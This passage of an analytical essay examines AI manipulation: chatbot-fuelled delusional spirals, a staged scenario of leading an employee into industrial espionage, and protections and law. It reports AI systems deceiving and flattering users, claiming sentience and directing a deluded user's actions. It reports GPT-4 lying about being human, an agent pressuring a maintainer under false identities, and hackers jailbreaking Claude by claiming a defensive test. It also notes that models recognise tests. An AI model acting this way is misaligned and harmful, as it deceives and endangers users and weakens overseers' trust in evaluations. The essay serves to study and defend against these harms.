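Telling him that chatbots flatter people might not be enough to protect him. In the simulations, users who knew about sycophancy could still grow confident in a false belief, because they could not tell exactly which replies to discount. The simulations don't measure how often this happens to real people, who don't follow Bayes' rule and who also hear from friends, colleagues and the neighbours.

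*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is the only study of both sides of the conversation in real cases. It examines about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Six people developed rituals, four felt they had supernatural powers, three felt someone was watching them, and two felt they had to tell the authorities or the press about their discoveries.

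Across all the logs, 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages presented the chatbot as sentient. Declarations of love and claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations. The researchers can't tell whether such messages keep people talking or people who talk for longer prompt them.

On average, each person exchanged more than 20,000 messages with a chatbot. Half of the 4,761 conversations had no more than about 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations accounts for much of the total. Tests that last 12 messages, like the one by Au Yeung and colleagues, probably miss whatever happens in the long ones.

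The logs include conversations with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and joined in with delusions, but there was too little data to tell whether it did so less than GPT-4o.

### How often it happens

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. The count includes only people who found the group, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The companies that run the chatbots can estimate that better because they can search all their conversations, though they also have an interest in finding low numbers.

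OpenAI published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). That study used an automated classifier to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 for signs that a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality, their values or their actions.

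| Company | What it looked for | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% of messages |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 conversations |

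At the time, ChatGPT had about 800 million users a week, so 0.07 per cent is around 560,000 people. OpenAI counted signs of illness in what users wrote, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to it. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300, or 0.33 per cent, has schizophrenia, so ChatGPT could have this many users with signs of psychosis without having made any of them ill.

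Anthropic's categories are closer to the question because they concern what the chatbot did. Its severe cases include conversations in which Claude emphatically confirmed that someone was persecuting the user, or that the user had a grand destiny. The word "potential" is important because the researchers usually could not see what a person believed or did after the conversation. The rates are per conversation, so someone who has hundreds of conversations a year has many more chances to encounter a bad one.

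Users gave the potentially distorting conversations more thumbs-up ratings than other conversations. When people later showed signs of having acted against their own values on Claude's advice, their ratings fell below average. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings are therefore a poor way for a company to find this problem.

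Psychiatric records provide a count that does not depend on the companies. In 2026, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark reported that they had searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. Worsening delusions were among the most common. The true number could be higher, because staff would have recorded chatbot use only if they asked about it or a patient mentioned it.

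### Whether the chatbot was the cause

About 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, according to a review of international studies by Jongsma and colleagues (2019). If ChatGPT's 800 million users are typical, more than 200,000 of them would do so each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would talk to it about what they were going through, and some would do something terrible. Newspapers and law firms would then find the most dramatic transcripts. We should therefore expect a few hundred striking cases even if chatbots were harmless, so showing that chatbots cause harm requires other evidence.

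Psychiatrists disagree about how much chatbots contribute to psychosis. Keith Sakata, at the University of California, San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had treated 12 people that year whose psychosis involved AI. He did not think AI was the only cause, and pointed to other problems in their lives, such as losing a job, but he argued that psychosis thrives when nothing challenges it. His colleague Joseph Pierre and others published the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her that she wasn't crazy. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she had barely slept and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either could have contributed.

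In *Delusions by Design?* (2025), Hamilton Morrin and colleagues think chatbots can reinforce delusions in people who are already vulnerable, but find it unclear whether a chatbot has ever produced psychosis in someone who was not. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their day, including radio and television, into their delusions, but chatbots can also answer their questions. James MacCabe, a specialist in psychosis at King's College London, has questioned the popular term "AI psychosis" because the reported cases mostly involve delusions without the hallucinations and disordered thinking that often accompany psychosis.

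The individual cases don't show how much the chatbots contributed. Soelberg and Chail had serious problems that the chatbot did not create. Torres had no known history of psychosis, but he was using ketamine and had just been through a break-up. The Gavalas family's lawyer says that Jonathan had no history of mental illness, but the Miami Herald found that he was getting divorced, faced a domestic violence charge and had stopped paying his mortgage. Such strains can contribute to mental illness, and the lack of a diagnosis does not show that he was well.

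For the question of whether an AI system can lead people to act, though, what made them ill matters less than what shaped their actions while they were ill, because someone who was going to become ill anyway can still do harm that he would not otherwise have done. A man in Gavalas's state might have become deluded without Gemini, but he very probably would not have driven to that storage facility on that day to meet a truck. If the complaint quotes the chats accurately, the chatbot supplied the address, the story about the truck and the instructions.

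### Choosing the victim

If the reports are broadly right, a chatbot can lead a person to act disastrously against his own interests while he misunderstands both his situation and what he is talking to. This can happen without threats, a human handler, or any aim that the system keeps from one week to the next. The experiments on persuasion and hidden goals, which had only a few dollars at stake, have not shown as much as this.

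These cases don't show that someone could use a chatbot to do this to a person of their choosing. Nobody picked Gavalas or Torres. They were rare users for whom all the necessary conditions were present, including the right vulnerability, a bad few months and many hours to spend on the conversation.

The acts were also poorly suited to an operator's purposes. The mission near Miami changed from a robot on a truck, to a plot against Google's own chief executive, then to a mannequin in a storage room, and none of it would have been useful to a criminal. Chail and Soelberg went after people they already hated or feared. A story built from the user's own beliefs and concerns tends to lead to something the user was already inclined to do, so an operator who wanted a particular act would have to keep steering the story back to it without losing the victim's trust.

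An operator could still write a persona and a goal into the system prompt, giving the model a fixed aim that Gemini, as far as anyone knows, lacked. Researchers have not tested whether this would make such a spiral easier to direct or would disrupt it, and an ethics committee probably would not approve the test. An operator who would accept any victim could try the persona on thousands of people, but one who needed a particular engineer would depend on her being lonely, sleepless and willing to talk to a machine for weeks.

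## A worked case: an employee led into industrial espionage

The theft of the pump designs has six stages: first contact, trust, the cover story, a harmless task, the harmful task and silence afterwards. Human spies have led real employees through the early stages many times. AI systems have carried out parts of several stages, mostly in trials with volunteers.

### First contact

In March 2017, a GE Aviation engineer in Cincinnati who specialised in jet-engine fan blades received a LinkedIn invitation to lecture at a university in Nanjing. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment in *United States v. Xu* (2024), the sender claimed to run the university's international office but was working with Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu and his colleagues had been inviting experts from foreign aviation companies to give such talks since 2013, hoping to obtain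 their employers' secrets.

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student who worked for Chinese intelligence, attracted some of his targets by advertising jobs at a fake consulting company he set up in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts he accepted when he pleaded guilty in 2020. He told investigators that more than 400 people sent their CVs, and that 90 per cent of them were American military or government staff with security clearances. He also searched for targets on a professional networking site. Once he had approached a few people, the site's software began suggesting new contacts, which did part of his searching for him although nobody had designed it to help spies. He checked the suggestions almost every day and said it felt almost like an addiction.

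Such approaches are common. In 2023, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some through LinkedIn, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. In November 2025, MI5 warned members of Parliament about "outreach at scale" on LinkedIn (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). In June 2026, MI5 and the security services of the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand publicly warned about fake recruiters. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* mentions thousands of adverts. None of these figures shows how many people replied.

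AI systems can write a convincing first message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding and colleagues had language models look up volunteers online and write each of them a personal email containing a link. The study had 101 participants. Of those who got the AI's emails, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary junk phishing. In 2025, Heiding helped the news agency Reuters send chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training and so has an interest in making the threat look serious, says that by March 2025 its AI-written test emails were fooling 24 per cent more people than those by its own experts.

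These trials measured clicks, which take a second and commit people to nothing. They did not test whether an engineer would start a conversation about her work with a stranger.

### Trust

Some of what the GE engineer trusted was real. The university existed, and he lectured there, combining the visit with a trip to see his family. His host then introduced him to Xu, who used a false name and posed as an official of a provincial science association. The engineer received $3,500 for his travel and the talk.

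Yeo got to know people more personally. One recruit, an army officer working at the Pentagon, met Yeo several times and told him that he was traumatised by his tours in Afghanistan. Another, at the State Department, told Yeo that he was unhappy at work and short of money.

Some evidence suggests that a language model can win this kind of trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues studied romance scams, in which criminals befriend people by text message for weeks before asking for money. In a small, week-long blinded trial, participants trusted a language model more than they trusted human operators. When asked to do something harmless, 46 per cent complied with the model and 18 per cent with the humans.

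The engineer's case requires much more than a week of friendly messages. Her false colleague had to know the company well enough to pass for an employee and have an account on the company chat. A model cannot get an account just by being friendly, so somebody would first have had to break into the system or find another accomplice.

### The cover story

Xu's cover story was an academic exchange, and Yeo's was market research for clients in Asia. Both stories hid who wanted the information, but not that some of it was off limits. The GE engineer told his hosts that he could not share the company's confidential information. Before he left, he then downloaded five of its restricted training files to his own computer without permission, and he did not tell GE about the invitation. He knew that he was breaking a rule, though he may not have known that he was dealing with a spy.

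Some recruits may prefer not to know whom their recruiter works for. *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, includes Canadian advice that recruiters may conceal this so that the recruit can plausibly deny knowing. The engineer at the pump company, however, did not suspect that anyone was hiding this from her. The closest precedents for her false drill are the quest games in Kharkiv.

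In the best-known case of AI supporting a cover story, thieves stole about 25 million dollars from Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's finance chief in Britain. He suspected a scam. The thieves then invited him to a video call, where he saw and heard deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) of the finance chief and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only when he later asked head office.

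Arup's employee was right to be suspicious, but he settled his doubts through a call the thieves had arranged. The AI's part was also smaller than it sounds. Hong Kong police said that the figures on the screen hardly interacted with him beyond asking him to introduce himself and giving him orders, and that the call then ended abruptly. Human criminals had chosen the firm, written the story and opened the bank accounts.

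AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a deliberately permissive test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve harmful code. The maintainer refused. No experiment has shown that a model can keep up a false security drill for weeks inside a company whose real security team could contradict it.

### A harmless task

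Human recruiters commonly begin with work that an honest client might order. The Five Eyes bulletin describes a pattern in which the candidate has an online interview and writes a trial report on a subject such as trade or defence in Asia. The recruiter then says that the client needs more privileged information for the next report. Each report pays from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, often from the account of somebody the writer has never met.

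The army officer wrote Yeo a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo paid at least $2,000 for it into the account of the officer's wife. The State Department employee wrote about a serving member of the cabinet. He worried that he would lose his pension if his employer found out, so by then he had his own reason to keep the arrangement secret.

AI systems can already get strangers to do small jobs. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to operate the website for the model, so it was far from hiring help on its own.

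The technical obstacle has since largely gone. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents find and book people for physical errands. A Wired reporter who signed up found that much of the work was publicity for AI start-ups. People who take these jobs usually know they are working for software, but they may not know what an errand is for. An agent could in principle divide a harmful plan into errands for several people, none of whom would see enough of it to object. Paying someone to deliver flowers doesn't show that an agent could lead that person to commit theft, and the services have produced no evidence that one could.

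### The harmful task

The later part of the GE case looks like a textbook example of a spy gradually getting control of an employee. Xu asked for specifications and details of the design process, then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and finally for the laptop itself, which the engineer was to bring to a meeting in Europe. The engineer seemed willing, and a retired CIA officer testified at trial that Xu appeared to think he had found a "very compliant" agent.

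But the FBI had interviewed the engineer in November 2017, and he had agreed to cooperate. The Sixth Circuit writes that he then contacted Xu at the FBI's direction, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* says FBI agents posed as him. On either account, Xu was now the one being deceived. GE helped the FBI choose a two-page document to send Xu, with a warning about confidential information. Xu travelled to Belgium in April 2018 with cash and blank memory cards, and police arrested him there. The trial judge estimated that Xu had intended to cause GE a loss of about 50 million dollars, cautiously assuming that a Chinese competitor would take 1 per cent of the market for one year.

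The engineer made an unauthorised download after receiving only an invitation and a promise to cover his travel costs. We can't tell from this case whether he would have brought his laptop to Europe if the FBI had never called.

Yeo's operation also stopped before its most harmful stage. His handlers wanted classified information from the army officer, and in November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States, planning to ask the officer for it and reveal that he worked for the Chinese government. American authorities arrested him after he landed, and a judge later sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

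Yeo's plan was the reverse of what happened to the pump engineer. He had deceived the officer about some fairly harmless reports but intended to be open about the serious crime. Classified documents may be hard to explain away because their markings show what they are. A false drill avoids this problem, since an exercise in stealing secrets would naturally involve files marked confidential. Neither Xu nor Yeo tried a false drill, so their cases are not evidence that one works on trained staff.

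The Arup theft went further than either, because the employee did the harmful act believing it was legitimate company business. But transferring money was part of his job, whereas copying designs to an outside folder was not part of the engineer's. People also ran the operation, so it shows how useful faked video can be to a thief, but not that a model could do the thief's part alone.

### Silence afterwards

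Xu told the GE engineer not to use his work email for sensitive material and suggested meeting in a coffee shop, where other GE employees would not see them. The recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin move conversations from job sites to encrypted messaging apps. Recruits often have their own reasons to say nothing, as the State Department employee did, with a pension to protect.

A person who thinks she has done nothing wrong is harder to keep quiet. The engineer said nothing because she thought the drill was still going on. After it was due to end, she might well have asked the security team how she had done, or told the story at lunch. A false drill is therefore probably better for getting one quick theft than for creating a lasting source, though a day of silence may be enough for a thief who needs only one copy of the designs.

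Chatbots have sometimes encouraged people to withdraw from others, as ChatGPT reportedly did with Eugene Torres. But his isolation grew out of a shared delusion, and nobody has shown that an AI system can keep a healthy employee quiet about a particular act for as long as an operator needs.

### From 10,000 people to five

Real success rates for the whole sequence are not public, so this example uses invented figures to show how the stages combine. Suppose an operator approaches 10,000 people and 5 per cent reply. If 10 per cent of those who reply accept the cover story, and 10 per cent of those who accept it carry out the harmful act, the operator succeeds with five people.

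| Stage (invented figures) | Share who continue | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | | 10,000 |
| Reply | 5% | 500 |
| Accept the story | 10% | 50 |
| Carry out the act | 10% | 5 |
| Get past one independent check | 10% | 0.5 |

The check might be a phone call to the real security office. If it stops 90 per cent of the thefts that would otherwise succeed, the operator can expect one theft for every two campaigns of this size. The chance of getting at least one copy from a single campaign falls from more than 99 per cent to about 39 per cent.

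An operator who needs one particular engineer has, on the same figures, a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, or 1 in 20,000 with the check. It is therefore far easier to find somebody who will do it than to make a given person do it. If the operator tried a hundred different stories on the same engineer, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that at least one worked. The real chance would be lower, because after three strange messages she would surely be suspicious of a fourth.

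Yeo's numbers at least support the same conclusion. More than 400 people answered his advert, but the U.S. Department of Justice describes only one who went on to write a report, an officer who never received the request for classified information. The department's statement presents the recruits it describes as examples, so there may have been others.

A mass mailing also isn't the best way to approach one person. Xu devoted months to the GE engineer, and a human spy can do that for only a few people at a time. An AI agent could research and write to thousands of people individually, which might raise all three percentages. Tailoring added less than a point in the persuasion experiments, which gives little reason to expect a large improvement, but those experiments did not involve weeks of contact.

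### When the same people pass every stage

Multiplying the percentages is correct if each one describes the people who remain after the previous stage. An operator or a researcher would probably take the percentages from separate studies of the general public, such as a phishing trial for the first stage and an experiment on belief for the second. The calculation then assumes that people who reply to a stranger are no more likely than others to believe the stranger's story. That is doubtful, because trusting people may be more likely to do both.

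Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people are very trusting and have a 50 per cent chance of passing each stage. To keep the overall averages at 5, 10 and 10 per cent, the other 9,500 must have chances of about 2.6, 7.9 and 7.9 per cent. The expected number of thefts is then

500 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 9,500 × 0.026 × 0.079 × 0.079 ≈ 64

The averages are the same as before, but there are about 13 times as many thefts, nearly all by people in the trusting group. A check that stopped 90 per cent of people in both groups would leave about six thefts. But if the check relies on people's own suspicion, the trusting group may skip it. If it stopped only half of that group, more than 30 thefts would get through.

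The dependence can also favour the company by making the true number lower than five. The staff with access to the best designs may have the most security training, and some people who answer a suspicious message do so only to find out who is behind it.

An employee who becomes suspicious can also protect others by reporting the message, so that the company can warn them. If this stopped half of all campaigns before any theft, and the other half produced ten thefts each, the average would still be five. But the operator would then have only about a 50 per cent chance of getting any designs.

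A chosen person would still be hard to control. Even if the operator somehow knew that the engineer belonged to the very trusting group, the chance that she would pass all three stages would be only 12.5 per cent.

### Whether an AI system has done all of it

As of October 2026, there is no publicly known, confirmed case of an AI system leading an employee through the whole sequence, from first contact to theft and silence. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a victim like the engineer would not know that her colleague was software, and a company that discovered the theft might not want to publicise it. The human cases became public largely because the FBI caught the handlers and prosecutors presented their messages in court.

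A thief seems more likely to use a model for some stages than to automate the whole operation. He can have it do the research and write the friendly messages, then take over if something goes wrong. The Arup thieves used AI for the faces and did the rest themselves.

AI did most of the work in a confirmed espionage campaign, but the campaign targeted computers rather than people. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Hackers who can take designs directly from a company's network do not need to befriend an engineer to get them. To get the model to cooperate, the hackers had told it that it was working for a legitimate security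 company on a defensive test, much the same story that the engineer believed.

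## What protects people, and who is responsible

Lawmakers like labels as a protection against AI influence because labels are cheap and few people object to knowing that a machine wrote what they are reading. But labels may not make people harder to persuade.

### Telling people that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

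The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the label made no detectable difference. Almost 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not ignored it. The AI label is unlikely to have reduced the messages' effect by more than two points compared with no label. Older people were somewhat less persuaded by messages labelled as AI-generated than by those labelled as human-written.

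Earlier results were mixed, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, people judged arguments to be less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as AI-written. That doesn't contradict the newer result, because a person can rate an argument as less persuasive and still change her mind just as much.

The messages in the 2025 experiment contained evidence, and the researchers had corrected any errors. If an argument rests on facts, it hardly matters who wrote it. A label should matter more when a message depends on who sent it, as with the one the pump engineer received. She trusted a colleague, and with a label she would have known that there was no colleague, but a thief would not attach one.

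### Warnings during the conversation

A warning that appears during a conversation can point to a particular message. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *AI Watchdog*, that appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. A language model separate from the chatbot reads each exchange, and when it detects manipulation, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and prompts the user to think again.

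The researchers tried it on 150 Americans, who used GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then to prepare a work presentation. The chatbot was instructed to manipulate the user in ten of its 28 messages. In those ten, it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, introduced a topic nobody had raised, or gave harmful advice. In one, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, and the researchers counted how often participants did what the chatbot steered them towards.

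| Protection (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged | Steers followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the differences in flagging between groups could be due to chance. Yet people who got the dismissable warning followed the chatbot's steering 18 percentage points less often than those with no protection. This was the only reduction the researchers could distinguish from chance. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with four of the 30 people (13 per cent) who got the warning.

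People apparently resisted manipulation without reporting that they had noticed it. The flags are an imperfect measure, because someone the dog has just warned about a message has little reason to flag it. But the groups also gave similar answers when asked at the end how much manipulation there had been.

In the shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, most people noticed that the assistant was steering them, but it still influenced them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another shopping study in which a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of the promotion. A tool that helps people recognise manipulation may not help them resist it, so researchers have to measure both recognition and resistance.

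About a third of the dog's warning barks in the most successful group came at messages with no instructions to manipulate. The dog may have worked partly by making people warier in general, which was the right response to the hotel but would be a nuisance with an honest chatbot. With 30 people in each group, it is also unclear whether making people write a reply weakened the warning.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a larger trial of a similar idea, with 488 Americans. They asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, and it had hidden instructions to push them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take big risks. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a small tag on every reply that used a manipulative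 tactic. Clicking the tag highlighted the wording, named the tactic and revealed the hidden goal.

People without these disclosures moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot promoted, while people with them moved only 3.3. The disclosures also made people trust the chatbot's intentions much less. They had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice, and the trial did not measure what people did afterwards. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because they repeatedly read on screen that the chatbot was manipulating them, and Orne's experiments with snakes and acid had the same problem.

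Even when they could see the tags, people went along with the conversation in 40.5 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent. The researchers worry that such a tool could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking when it may be best to leave.

The tags also came from the chatbot's own plan, which the researchers made it write before each reply and which no real tool would have. When they had another language model find the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two human annotators barely more than chance would predict. The humans agreed only moderately with each other. The detector in AI Watchdog did better, but it was looking for five fairly blatant tactics.

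Neither tool would have helped the engineer much. An honest security officer could have sent her the same request word for word. The request was manipulative because the folder belonged to a competitor, and no detector could have identified that from the text.

### Checks at work

A workplace rule can stop a theft even if nobody notices anything wrong. One such rule is to confirm any unusual request through a second channel, such as a phone call to a number in the company directory. The rule fails if the thieves also control that channel, as they did with the video call at Arup.

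Another rule is that two people must approve any transfer of confidential files outside the company. This adds little protection if the engineer tells her manager that security has asked for the files and the manager doesn't check. It works better if the second person has to answer a separate question, such as who owns the folder. Software can block the upload until both have approved it, even if the employee sincerely believes the request is legitimate, as well as when the employee is dishonest.

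A company can also make the cover story less believable by announcing rules for its security exercises. It can promise that no exercise will ever involve moving real confidential files, and that anyone may phone to ask whether an exercise is genuine, while still keeping the dates secret. Under such rules, the engineer could have recognized the request to copy the designs for a drill as a sign of theft.

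Even a real security test may lack permission from the right person. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two security testers inside a county courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired them to break in and given them a letter of authorisation, but the county disputed the state's right to permit the break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

There is little controlled evidence on how many thefts these rules prevent. Researchers have studied staff training more closely, with discouraging results. In an eight-month randomised trial at an American healthcare organisation, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Training made employees only about two percentage points less likely to fall for the emails. Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and found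 that showing people a training page after they clicked could make them more likely to click again. But when employees reported suspicious emails, the company could detect new phishing campaigns quickly.

Both studies tested emails from strangers, and training might help employees even less against a colleague they have known for several weeks. A company is probably better off with rules that still work when an employee has been fooled.

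### What developers test for

Developers can test how well a model manipulates people before they release it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its danger threshold for harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) limits the threshold to substantial effects in "identified high stakes contexts" that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the company must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

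Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft as strictly as one that could help people build biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. The company argues against more costly measures because manipulation does damage more slowly and society can defend itself. It says the threshold may change substantially.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, published in December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and the company had rated GPT-4o's persuasive writing just inside the "medium" band. The revised framework was reserved for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm also had to be measurable, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI said it would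 deal with persuasion through its rules on how models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, including tests by outsiders. Its executive summary, which the AI blogger Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, names three thresholds that the model may be approaching, on cyberattacks, biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Manipulation is not among them, and the chapter on safeguards against misuse has no section on it.

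Zvi also writes that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that the effect on the results is unclear. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, developers will underestimate how often it manipulates people without being told to.

The main reason to treat manipulation as a severe risk is scale. A human con artist can work on only a few people at a time, while one model can hold millions of conversations with the same aim. A small effect on each person could then change the result of a close election. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also show that current models already change opinions by text better than professionals do. A formal threshold gives a company a reason to keep testing before anything goes badly wrong.

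The best argument against it is that nobody knows how to tell when a model has reached a dangerous level. In the DeepMind studies, raters could not agree on difficult examples of manipulation. King concludes from the same studies that success in one subject doesn't predict success in another, so a model that seems harmless when discussing supplements could still be dangerous in finance. There is also more time to respond than after the release of a virus, because opponents can answer a false claim and most of the opinion changes in the experiments faded within months.

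Testing still seems worthwhile, because the studies cost little compared with training a model. But neither company's framework is very relevant to the engineer's case, because the theft of one set of pump designs falls far short of severe harm under either definition. Her protection would depend more on whether the model refused to pose as a human colleague and whether its developer noticed what the thief was using it for. A thief who downloads a freely available model can avoid the developer's monitoring altogether and can often train the model not to refuse.

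### The ban in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets all of the article's conditions. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The false drill was plainly deceptive. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission gives the similar example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. The Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it, as happened with the model that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings.

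The technique must also materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that objective. The article defines this as appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The lie did this to the engineer by keeping her from knowing who owned the folder, the one fact she needed.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the engineer, another person or a group. Financial harm can count. The company's loss is the obvious example, though it is unclear from the article whether a company counts as "another person". The engineer could lose her job and face a criminal investigation, which would probably be enough. A customer's loss from buying an overpriced vacuum cleaner probably would not be significant.

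Her case therefore seems to fall under the ban, at least if the thief or the victim is in the EU. The ban adds little against the thief, who has already broken older laws. The article could matter more for a company whose chatbot manipulates customers without anyone planning it, because the article covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. But the harm must still be significant, and someone would have to show that the chatbot caused it.

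### Who committed the theft

The engineer has a good defence under the criminal law of most countries. A mistake of fact excuses someone if it meant they lacked the state of mind that the crime requires. American law on stealing trade secrets, for instance, requires that the person means to benefit someone other than the owner and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed, but the engineer meant to help the owner. Her mistake would not necessarily protect her against a charge that requires only carelessness, or against her employer's disciplinary rules.

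The thief is still guilty even though she was the one who copied the files. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime by using someone who lacks a guilty mind is treated as having committed it himself. In an English case of 1840, Catherine Michael gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court held Michael guilty of murder even though the nurse had not given the baby the laudanum herself.

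German courts have applied the same idea to a victim who acted against herself. In a case the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1983, a man had persuaded a young woman that he came from the star Sirius and that she could leave her old body and wake up in a new one beside Lake Geneva. She took out life insurance in his favour, got into the bath and dropped in a running hairdryer while he gave instructions by phone. She survived, and the court upheld his conviction for attempted murder because he had concealed from her that she would be killing herself.

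She is close to the extreme case of someone who harms herself because she believes a false picture of reality. He needed a long friendship in which she came to trust him completely, but he didn't need hypnosis or AI.

A deceived person loses the defence if she deliberately avoids finding out the truth. The US Supreme Court set out the test for this wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Failing to notice a risk she should have noticed does not count as wilful blindness. The engineer suspected nothing, so she keeps the defence. A recruit who guesses that his "consulting client" is a foreign spy and deliberately avoids asking may lose it.

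Prosecutors usually have to infer what a person believed from what they did, and the Kim Jong-nam trials ended without a court deciding what the two women knew. The engineer received the cover story in writing, so she can show what her colleague told her if the company keeps its chat logs.

### When the deceiver is software

A thief who sets up an AI system to get the designs has much the same responsibility as one who deceives the engineer himself. He intended the theft, the software was his tool, and the engineer was an innocent agent. He probably could not avoid responsibility by saying that he neither chose her nor wrote the story about the drill.

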